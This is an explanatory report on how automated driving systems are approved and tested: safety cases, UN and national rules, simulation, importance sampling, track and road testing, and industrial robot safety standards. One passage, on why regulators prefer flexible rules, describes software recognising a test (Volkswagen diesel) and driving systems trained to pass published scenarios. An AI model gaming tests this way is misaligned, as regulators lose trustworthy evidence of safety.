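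In the safety case, the manufacturer must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human. Draft guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and favours no particular approach. Their choice can make the standard easier or harder to meet. At 50 kilometres per hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels about seven metres further before braking than one who reacts in one second. A manufacturer that uses the slower-reacting driver as its benchmark can class more collisions as unavoidable.

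Manufacturers must provide test evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The rules cover some situations in detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that an annex describes the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. When a campaign group asked for animals to count as road users, some experts wondered whether an automated driving system would then have to respond to insects.

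Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185. Under the draft GTR, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley. Countries that use type approval recognise one another's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one can be sold in the others. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive such vehicles. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Many countries will therefore depend on the quality of one authority's review of the safety case.

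**Reporting and data recording.** Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the ODD, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. A taxi that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone does not clearly fit any of these categories. Every vehicle also needs a data storage system that logs the behaviour of the ADS, so that investigators can determine who or what was responsible. It must also have a function that lets someone disable the ADS remotely until it is authorised to restart.

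The European Commission has proposed additional indicators that would give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that tested two measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would pick out the crash about 88% of the time, and the time measure about 83%. Both measures are useful for rear-end collisions, but neither would flag a taxi that passes a school bus with plenty of room on a clear road.

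The rules also assume that the software does no online learning.

### Approval in the United States, the EU, Britain and China

The United States examines automated driving systems (ADS) least before deployment. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how well an ADS drives. In 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" that performance. Six years later it is still working on voluntary guidance. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* will replace a 2017 document and appear chapter by chapter. NHTSA opened the docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance.

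The European Union already required much of what the UN rules now contain. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles sets performance requirements and tests. It also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to show through documentation that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon, which would make compliance a condition of sale for vehicles at Level 3 and above.

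Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate step in which the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving. Ministers must base the authorisation test on a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The second aim matters because a fleet could match careful drivers and still make the roads more dangerous by adding traffic. The principles are still a draft, which the UK government put out for consultation in June in its *Statement of Safety Principles* (2026), with a section on the UN regulation.

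China has gone furthest towards detailed rules. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. Before launching a model, a carmaker must describe the system's functions, architecture, operating principles and risks to regulators, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. Under the version summarised in March in IGARR's *China* (2026), assessors examine the safety case and run conformity tests. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.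 The comment period on the final draft ran only from 16 to 24 June, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026).

### Weaknesses of approval by documents

The manufacturer chooses the recordings of buses, builds the simulator, runs the tests and writes up the results. An assessor can ask for more, but rarely has an independent measurement of how often the detector misses a bus. The authority's own tests add little. If the vehicle makes no errors at fifty staged bus stops, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate at such stops below 6%. Such a check may expose a gross fault or a misleading document, but it cannot confirm a claim of one failure in 1,000.

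The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias as a remaining difficulty, and note that engineers sometimes write the formal argument to document decisions they have already made. In a well-known case from military aviation, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because of its long flying record, and had missed serious dangers. A developer whose vehicles have driven millions of miles without trouble could easily make the same assumption.

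Defeaters are meant to counter this bias, and they work best when somebody outside the project looks for them. A bus driver, for example, might have realized sooner than the engineers did that a truck could hide the lights.

Britain has also pointed to a more basic problem with the UN rules, a mismatch between the requirements in Regulation No. 185 and the section on how authorities assess them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper dated 1 October 2026 identified requirements with no specific assessment, assessments with no corresponding requirement, and cases where the two did not map directly onto each other. Britain asks whether to keep the assessment section, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it.

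An authority can still question a manufacturer about a requirement that has no matching assessment. But one authority may do this much less thoroughly than another, which would still have to recognise any approval the first one grants. Manufacturers would then have a reason to apply to the authority that asks the easiest questions.

A longer British list includes faults that affect reporting. The definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, some rows are missing from the reporting templates, and the rules do not require vehicles to record when someone disables an ADS remotely. The European Commission has separately proposed objective, measurable criteria for reportable events. Drafters can fix such defects, and countries set up a workshop on implementation in October to compare interpretations. But the plan for the next phase of amendments runs to 2028, so authorities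 may grant approvals for some time before the text is consistent.

Responsibility for the evidence could also become harder to trace. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether an authority could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. A software company could then sell its system to several carmakers after one audit, without a new assessment for each model. The paper also warns that the companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the school bus case, the software company would know how well its detector works, while the carmaker would know where it had mounted the cameras.

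### Why regulators still prefer flexible rules

Fixed tests would make approvals easier to compare, and outsiders could repeat them. But companies can also design products specifically to pass them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. If developers train a driving system on scenarios close to the published ones, it could learn to stop more reliably for the bus used in a test than for other buses, even if nobody intended to cheat.

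A single set of tests would also have to suit a city taxi, a motorway truck and a slow campus shuttle. A motorway-merging test is irrelevant to the shuttle, but a general rule about driving safely within the ODD applies to all three. In its comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft GTR's focus on performance rather than prescriptive rules (AAMVA, 2026). In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher and one of Chen's co-authors, praises the regulation as neutral about technology and use, and expects it to prevent the fragmented national approaches that have meant extra work for developers.

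These are good reasons to keep the requirements general, but not to leave it unclear how an authority should assess them. An authority could keep a large private pool of scenarios and draw a different sample for each application. This would avoid both a published target and complete dependence on the manufacturer. China combines a safety case with conformity tests, which suggests that regulators can use both. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) sensibly treats the UN rules as the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

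### Driving by a single end-to-end model

The software in the school bus example has a separate detector, predictor and planner. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider end-to-end systems, which don't separate these parts. In its paper, Japan said that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on detailed maps. It was concerned that outsiders have little insight into how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

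Much of the school bus safety case still applies. The main claim is the same, because anyone can see whether the taxi remains stopped. The evidence about brakes and backup computers, the limits of the ODD, the audit of the company and the duty to report are also unchanged. Whole-vehicle tests with staged and simulated buses are still valid.

The three sub-claims are harder to support with a single model. Without a list of detected objects, engineers cannot measure separately how often the model recognises flashing lights. They also lose evidence that was easy to gather, since running a detector on 100,000 labelled images takes far less effort than simulating 100,000 complete bus stops. The hidden-lights assumption is harder to examine too, because engineers can no longer remove the lights from a separate planner's input and see what it does. They have to stage or simulate the truck instead.

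Researchers can recover some of this visibility. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a driving model built without labelled intermediate steps, and a second network, a sparse autoencoder, that separates the model's internal activity into features. The features helped the researchers steer and improve the model. A feature that reliably tracked flashing bus lights could partly replace the missing detector output. But the model's reported driving results come from "open-loop" tests, which compare its plans with recorded drives and never let it control a car. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether it would keep waiting at a bus.

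Poor reproducibility weakens the remaining tests. Small differences in light, timing or position may change what the model does, so a single pass proves little. If the model wrongly drives off in one in 50 attempts at the same bus stop, it would still pass three runs in a row 94% of the time. Testers would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and those runs would cover only one arrangement of one bus.

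Root causes matter most after a failure. If a taxi with separate components passes a school bus, its log may show that the detector stopped detecting the bus's lights or that the planner failed to respond to them. Engineers then know which sub-claim was false and what else depended on it. With a single model, the log shows what the taxi did and what its cameras recorded. Engineers can retrain the model on similar scenes, but they cannot be sure whether they have corrected its recognition of lights in general or only its response to scenes like that one. The required data recorder doesn't solve this problem because it records the taxi's behaviour but not the cause.

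One of the two main ways developers can fill the gap is to rely more on evidence about how they built the system. Chen and colleagues, including an engineer from the end-to-end driving company Wayve, organise their safety case around requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and examine people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment for each. In October, the Netherlands made a similar proposal to a UN group for an audited AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it would avoid product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates. That would spare manufacturers a lot of work, but it would also remove some of the few checks on the product itself, when an end-to-end model has already made the rest of the evidence less direct.

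The other way is to put a separate safety layer around the model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, expects practical systems to need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner. It finds that public evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark results, with formal verification much less developed. For the school bus, a separate detector could forbid the taxi to move while red lights flash. The safety case would then again include a claim about detection, which engineers could test on labelled images. The layer would need its own evidence, especially if it is also learned, and somebody would have to write such a rule for every hazard that matters. The vehicle would still depend on the single model for hazards nobody has thought of.

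Japan has not proposed specific requirements yet. It suggests that countries first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, and then amend the text. GlobalAutoRegs lists the subject on the agenda for the drafting group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect before any such amendment, so the first authorities to receive an application for an end-to-end vehicle will have to decide for themselves to what extent whole-vehicle testing can make up for the missing sub-claims.

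## Simulation, track tests and supervised driving on public roads

Most test results in a safety case come from situations that engineers set up. In each one, they test a known release of the software in a simulator, on a closed track, or on a public road with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who can take over.

### From one scenario to thousands of tests

To test how a car responds when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, engineers list what can vary: the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, the gap between the van and the car's path, and how far ahead of the car the pedestrian comes into view. They give each quantity a range, based on traffic data or the limits of the ODD. Picking one value from each range gives a test that a computer can run.

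Small differences in these values can decide the result. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14.4 metres to stop from 40 kilometres per hour and 20.7 metres from 50. If the pedestrian appears 18 metres ahead, the car stops in time at the lower speed but hits her at the higher one. Tests close to such a boundary are especially useful because a slight loss of performance shows up there first.

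Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten values for each of four quantities make 10,000 tests, and adding ten kinds each of clothing, light, rain and slope raises the total to 100 million. Engineers therefore have to choose which cases to test. They can draw cases as often as they occur on the road, which represents real driving fairly but makes nearly all the tests easy. Searching for failures instead finds weaknesses quickly but doesn't show how often those weaknesses would matter.

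*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing test cases from a pool of 55,920 ordinary 15-second stretches of driving and 90 crashes, all from a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving. The algorithm picks 118 cases that cover the pool, including its rare situations, and weights each one so that the set as a whole resembles the pool. The weighted results give a single score. A score of 2.5 means that the system is 2.5 times as likely to crash as human drivers.

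A track could stage 118 cases, which is an advantage. But the algorithm compares cases by 48 numbers that describe only the motion of the car and the nearest vehicle, so a pedestrian behind a van would barely affect them.

### Importance sampling

Testers can also make dangerous cases far more common than they are on the road and then correct the result mathematically. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is how often case x occurs on the road and q(x) is how often it occurs in the tests, the estimated crash rate after n tests is:

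crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here c(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the weight of the test.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out very late in one of every 1,000 encounters near a parked van. The car hits her in 2% of the late cases and never in the others, so the true rate is 2 crashes per 100,000 encounters. If late cases were as rare in testing as on the road, testers would need about 500,000 tests to see ten crashes. Instead, they make half of their tests late cases.

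| Case | Share on the road | Share of tests | Weight | Crashes in 1,000 tests | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Other | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.02 by 1,000 gives 2 per 100,000, the right answer from 1,000 tests.

The method works only if every case that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the tests. Even then, it can miss a weakness in the cases that testers considered easy. Suppose low sun makes the car hit one pedestrian in 10,000 in these cases. That adds about 10 crashes per 100,000 encounters, five times as many as the late cases cause, yet 500 tests would miss the weakness 95% of the time. If one such crash occurred in the tests, its large weight would make the estimate about 100 times higher. The estimate also depends on the traffic data. If pedestrians step out late twice as often as the data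 indicate, the true rate of late-pedestrian crashes is double the estimate.

In longer scenes, a test's weight is the product of many ratios, one for each decision by each surrounding road user, so a few tests with very large weights can dominate the result. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports that this makes importance sampling severely inefficient for complex scenarios.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a crash rate by changing very little of the traffic. They trained simulated cars to drive normally except at selected moments, when a selected car made a hostile move such as cutting in. The training used only the moments when a crash was possible. On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested system crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 runs,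 compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in normal simulated traffic. After weighting to correct for the added hostile moves, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The method needed about 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. The same hostile traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model without any adjustment, which is useful for a product whose software keeps changing.

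Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks with virtual traffic around it. They estimated its crash rate to within 30% after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. The ordinary method takes more than 20 million runs.

Feng and colleagues' method greatly reduces the testing needed to estimate how a car would perform in simulated normal driving. They call their estimates unbiased because the estimates agree on average with that simulation, which may differ from driving on real roads. The experiments varied the roads and the surrounding vehicles but not the weather. In the track tests, the car's sensors never had to detect another real vehicle.

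### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Real crashes are another source of scenarios. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one driver at a time with a simulated Waymo car. When it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. In the other three, another vehicle hit it from behind. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the car avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20 simulations that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

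The score of 52 out of 52 is less surprising than it looks, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid many such crashes without needing any skill in an emergency.

In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore used a harder comparison. Their benchmark, called NIEON, is a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which no real person manages. In 16 of the reconstructed conflicts, the Waymo car prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. The car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. Both entered each conflict the same way, so the difference came only from how they reacted.

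Waymo has replaced that software many times, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2021 study also simulated each crash only once, from police records that leave speeds and timings uncertain, and slightly different reconstructions could erase a difference of two collisions in 16. It covered only crashes that people had, but an ADS may crash in situations that people handle easily.

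### How well simulation matches reality

A simulator can create false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, and people can be injured as a result. It can also raise a false alarm, where the car fails only in simulation. This is less serious, but it wastes engineers' time.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Most used less direct measures, such as how closely simulated images resemble real ones. An image can become more realistic without changing what the car does, while a small timing error can change the result of a test close to the braking limit. The review covers only peer-reviewed research, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

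In an earlier experiment, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran the same driving software in four ways, over hundreds of tests with matching tracks and obstacles (*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025).

| Method | What the software sees | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Simulated images and depth readings | Simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated images and depth readings | Real car |
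| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with virtual objects added | Real car |
| Real-world test | Real sensor data | Real car |

Mixed reality reproduced the real failures best. Unrealistic sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than unrealistic motion did, so putting a real car into a simulated world fixed the smaller problem, unrealistic motion. The tests used a small model car on indoor tracks a few metres across. The relative effects of sensor data and motion might differ for a full-size car at 50 kilometres per hour, because tyres and brakes matter much more at that speed.

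In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), engineers at several companies described similar trouble with sensors. A simulator can be good enough for testing planning but not perception, because shadows and reflections take a lot of resources to reproduce. In the van scenario, a planning test may give the software the pedestrian's exact position as soon as she clears the van. A real detector may need several camera images to recognise her, and at 50 kilometres per hour the car travels another 1.4 metres with every extra tenth of a second.

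Some researchers run each test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a genuine defect if it occurs in all three simulators, and as invalid if it depends on the simulator. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it could increase false confidence, because the one simulator in which the car fails may be the only one that models wet brakes correctly. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with physical tests.

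### Simulators that are learned models

Some simulators are trained on recorded drives. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns a recording into a three-dimensional scene and generates camera and lidar data from positions the recording car never occupied. The tested car can then brake or steer differently from the original driver.

Li and colleagues checked the images by measuring how well a driving model called UniAD detected objects in them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. UniAD scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on generated images from the recorded path, and 0.242 on generated images from three metres to the side. The best of six other methods did about as well as AETHER on the recorded path. Flaws in the images may therefore cause a collision in such a simulator, and the risk is greatest when the car leaves the recorded path to swerve around a pedestrian. For this reason, AETHER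 marks each moment of a test as trustworthy only while the car stays close enough to that path.

The surrounding traffic can distort the results too. If the simulator replays recorded vehicles, they can't brake for a car that behaves differently from the one in the recording. Li and colleagues found that replay inflated the overall number of collisions but undercounted those the tested car caused. Traffic controlled by a learned model can react to the tested car, and the model in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) also reproduced real rates, types and severities of crashes. But it learned from traffic among human drivers, and people may behave differently around an automated car.

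A more serious problem arises when the simulator and the driving software learn from the same data or, as at Waymo, derive from the same model. Suppose the training recordings include hardly any wheelchair users emerging from between parked vehicles. The car may detect such a person late, but the simulator may never generate one, in which case the car passes every test. Running a million more tests would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not correct the error that the simulator and the driving software share.

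Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues advise keeping the evaluation data separate from the data used to train the software and the simulator. This helps only if the evaluation data cover what the training data missed, and a second set of recordings from the same streets may have the same gap. Physical tests in which an outsider chooses the people and objects would be a better check.

### Track tests

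On a closed track, a soft dummy on a motorised platform can emerge from behind a real van at a chosen moment. This tests the car's actual sensors, computer, tyres and brakes. But staff have to reset the scene after each run, so a track programme has hundreds of runs, compared with millions in simulation. The dummy's movement is also less lifelike than engineers would want, and the tarmac is usually cleaner than on a public road.

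Artificial weather needs its own checks, because sprinklers may deliver the right amount of water per hour and still affect a camera differently from a storm. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which examines simulated rain in perception tests, proposes asking of any simulated condition whether testers can measure how it differs from the real one and whether the difference changes the conclusion of the test.

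Track runs are also the best way to check a simulator. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared but the real car brakes at only 6. If each is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour with the pedestrian 21 metres ahead, the simulated car stops 30 centimetres short of her, while the real one hits her at about 18 kilometres per hour. A few braking runs on the track would reveal the error, and engineers could then correct thousands of simulated results.

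*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) shows how this works for a manoeuvre too dangerous to test freely, the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. The researchers used simulation to find relatively safe conditions, drove the real car in them, and compared the measurements. The real car reached only 5.6 metres per second, against 12.8 in simulation. Measurements of the path's shape carried over directly, but rates of rotation carried over only after adjusting for the difference in speed. The errors in sideways acceleration and body roll contradicted each other, since a car that corners harder should lean more. The researchers could not have found this defect from the simulation or the track data alone.

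### What regulators ask before accepting simulation

Regulators want to know when a simulated test can replace a physical one. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator outside the conditions compared. For example, a simulator that matches track results at 50 kilometres per hour on dry tarmac would need further justification for use at 80 in rain. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP also checks virtual tests against physical ones, but its procedure lets the simulated car have perfect perception. A good result is therefore evidence about steering and braking, but says very little about whether the car would detect a pedestrian.

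The UN is discussing virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical tests across its vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a workshop on this that was reported to the World Forum in November 2026. Britain and the European Commission have a proposal based on Regulation No. 185, and the manufacturers' association OICA prefers what it calls a multi-layer approach. Countries have not settled how to grade a simulator's credibility, what qualifications the assessors need, or how to handle uncertainty and safety margins. They plan another workshop in January.

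The safety margin is probably the most important of these. In the braking example, the real car needs 2.3 metres more than the simulated one to stop. An authority could accept only simulated runs in which the car stops short of the pedestrian by more than 2.3 metres plus an allowance for variation between runs. Such a margin is easy to set for braking, where everyone can agree on a distance, but nobody has an equally simple one for a detector that may or may not recognise a person.

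High overall agreement between simulator and track can hide failures that the simulator misses. Suppose testers run 100 scenarios in both. The car passes both versions of 90 and fails both versions of four. It fails another four only in simulation and two only on the track. The simulator matches the track in 94% of scenarios but misses two of the six track failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore want studies to report all four counts, and an authority could reasonably demand the same from a manufacturer.

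### Supervised driving and the California permits

On public roads, the software encounters situations that nobody planned. A safety driver watches and takes over if necessary, but this protection depends on the driver staying alert through long periods when nothing happens. Engineers can turn recordings of the drives into new test scenarios.

California has the best-known permit system, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer tests first with a safety driver and then without one, after which it can apply for commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

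The revised rules allowed heavy driverless trucks in California for the first time. In August, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

The mileage requirement sets a minimum level of experience. Waymo's present fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. At the 2013 injury rate, human drivers would cause about 0.04 injuries over that distance, so a clean record is almost no evidence about a vehicle's injury rate. The DMV's announcement doesn't mention a requirement to drive all the miles with the same software release.

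The powers that apply after a permit is issued may matter more. The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate. Since July, police who see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can also issue a notice, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In November the DMV barred Waymo, by then well past the testing stages, from the state's freeways after recent incidents and called its cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

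A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. California published disengagement counts for years, and journalists and researchers used them to rank companies because few other figures were public. In 2021 companies drove 4.1 million test miles in the state, and the best result was more than 50,000 miles per intervention, according to *Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Deep-Learning-Based Heterogeneous Driver Models*. Feng and colleagues compare a similar figure with the human crash rate of about one per 530,000 miles, but acknowledge criticism that disengagement rates are biased.

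The comparison makes the software look about ten times worse than people, but a takeover isn't a crash. A cautious driver may take over because a cyclist looks unsteady, even though the car was already slowing down, while another may trust the car and wait. A company that tests in a crowded city centre will record more takeovers than one that tests on wide suburban roads, even if its software is better, and it could improve its figure by moving its tests there. Ranking companies publicly by this number also gives them a reason to tell their drivers to intervene less, which could make testing less safe.

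Engineers can learn more from a takeover by simulating what would have happened without it. The takeover counts as a serious failure if the simulated car would have hit a cyclist, but not if it would have stopped. The result depends on how accurate the simulator is, but it does concern safety. California's new reporting rules focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, together with miles driven. These are better measures than takeover counts, though they have the same limits as any count of near misses.

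### Situations nobody listed

Engineers can test a pedestrian at every speed and distance without considering one who is carrying a mattress that hides their legs. If the list of test scenarios omits this case, no choice of samples or weights will add it. Importance sampling then gives the case a test frequency of zero, and the calculated crash rate looks just as precise as it would if the list were complete.

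Road driving turns up such cases, but slowly. Suppose the software would handle 1,000 kinds of unlisted situation badly, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car would then meet one about every 10,000 miles, so a company that drives California's 50,000 miles would meet about five. If it added those five to its scenarios and fixed them all, about 995 would remain.

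## Testing and certifying industrial robots that use machine learning

The integrator who builds a robot cell can prevent many unexpected situations with a fence, fixed lighting and a limited range of parts. Robot safety engineers therefore start with the cell's layout and then decide what its electronics have to do. ISO 10218 describes this process. Part 1 covers the robot arm, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, parts, program and surrounding equipment.

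### From risk assessment to a tested cell

Suppose a robot arm with learned picking software lifts metal castings out of a bin, and a worker brings a new bin every hour. The integrator lists everything people do in the cell, including cleaning and clearing jams, and works out how each task could injure someone. The arm could crush the worker against the bin, for example. The best remedy is to design the hazard out, perhaps by having the worker leave the bin on a conveyor outside the arm's reach. If the worker still has to go in, the integrator adds a guard or a safety function, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm, before turning to warnings and training.

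Machine builders usually take the required reliability of each safety function from ISO 13849, which has five performance levels, from a to e. The level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. In the castings cell, the injury is serious, an hourly visit counts as infrequent, and the arm is too fast to dodge. This requires level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a cell running 4,000 hours a year, that is less than one in 250 years on average. If the worker went in every five minutes, the requirement would rise to level e, which is ten times stricter.

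Engineers calculate these figures from the failure rates of relays, processors and sensors, and from how well the circuit detects its own faults. The calculation doesn't cover cases where a machine-learning detector misses a kneeling worker even though its hardware is working correctly.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition makes explicit the functional safety requirements that were only implied in the old one. In Part 1, ISO (2025) divides robots into Class I and Class II, with different functional safety requirements, and adds a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work beside people. ISO (2025) no longer uses the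 term "collaborative robot" there, because only a complete application can be safe to work beside. An arm that may be harmless when moving foam blocks is dangerous when holding a knife. Both parts now include cybersecurity requirements, but neither has a clause devoted to machine learning.

Before the cell goes into use, the integrator tests it on site. In the castings cell, this means tripping the scanner from several directions, measuring how long the arm takes to stop from full speed with the heaviest casting, and checking that the arm doesn't restart while someone is inside. The arm's manufacturer has already measured stopping times and distances using a method in Part 1, but a heavier gripper can change them. Learned picking software complicates these tests because the arm may take a different path for every casting. The integrator can't check every path, so the tests have to use the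 highest speed and longest reach that the safety controller permits.

### The separation distance

In a cell without a fence, the arm has to stop before anyone can reach it. Part 2 includes a method for this, speed and separation monitoring, with a minimum distance between person and robot:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the arm's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

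Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at 1.0 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The developer then supplies a new person detector that recognises more people but takes 0.2 seconds longer.

| Part of the distance | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
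| Arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Arm's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowance for reaching in | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Measurement uncertainty | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.71 m |

The update improves accuracy but invalidates the cell. If the integrator leaves the distance at 1.19 metres, the person and the arm could meet while the arm is still moving, because together they can cover 1.41 metres before it stops. Greater precision can't make up for the delay, since even a detector with no measurement error would reduce the extra 0.52 metres by only 0.10.

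The factory could enlarge the monitored area if it has the space, or slow the arm down. With the same braking, the arm would have to slow from 1.0 to about 0.48 metres per second to be safe at 1.19 metres, and each movement would take about twice as long. A factory manager might reasonably prefer to keep the old detector.

The reaction time in the formula has to be the longest possible. A neural network that shares a processor with other programs may usually respond in 50 milliseconds but occasionally take 300, which a test of its average speed would miss. The formula also assumes that the person is detected, because it has no term for missed detections. A new version of the detector therefore needs one test for its longest delay and another for the people it misses.

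### Contact force and pressure

In cells where robots work so close to people that contact is likely, Part 2 allows power and force limiting, in which the arm may touch someone but not hard enough to injure them. The force limits differ by body region. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 set the limit for a hand trapped against a hard surface at 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and allowed twice that for a brief knock where the hand can move away.

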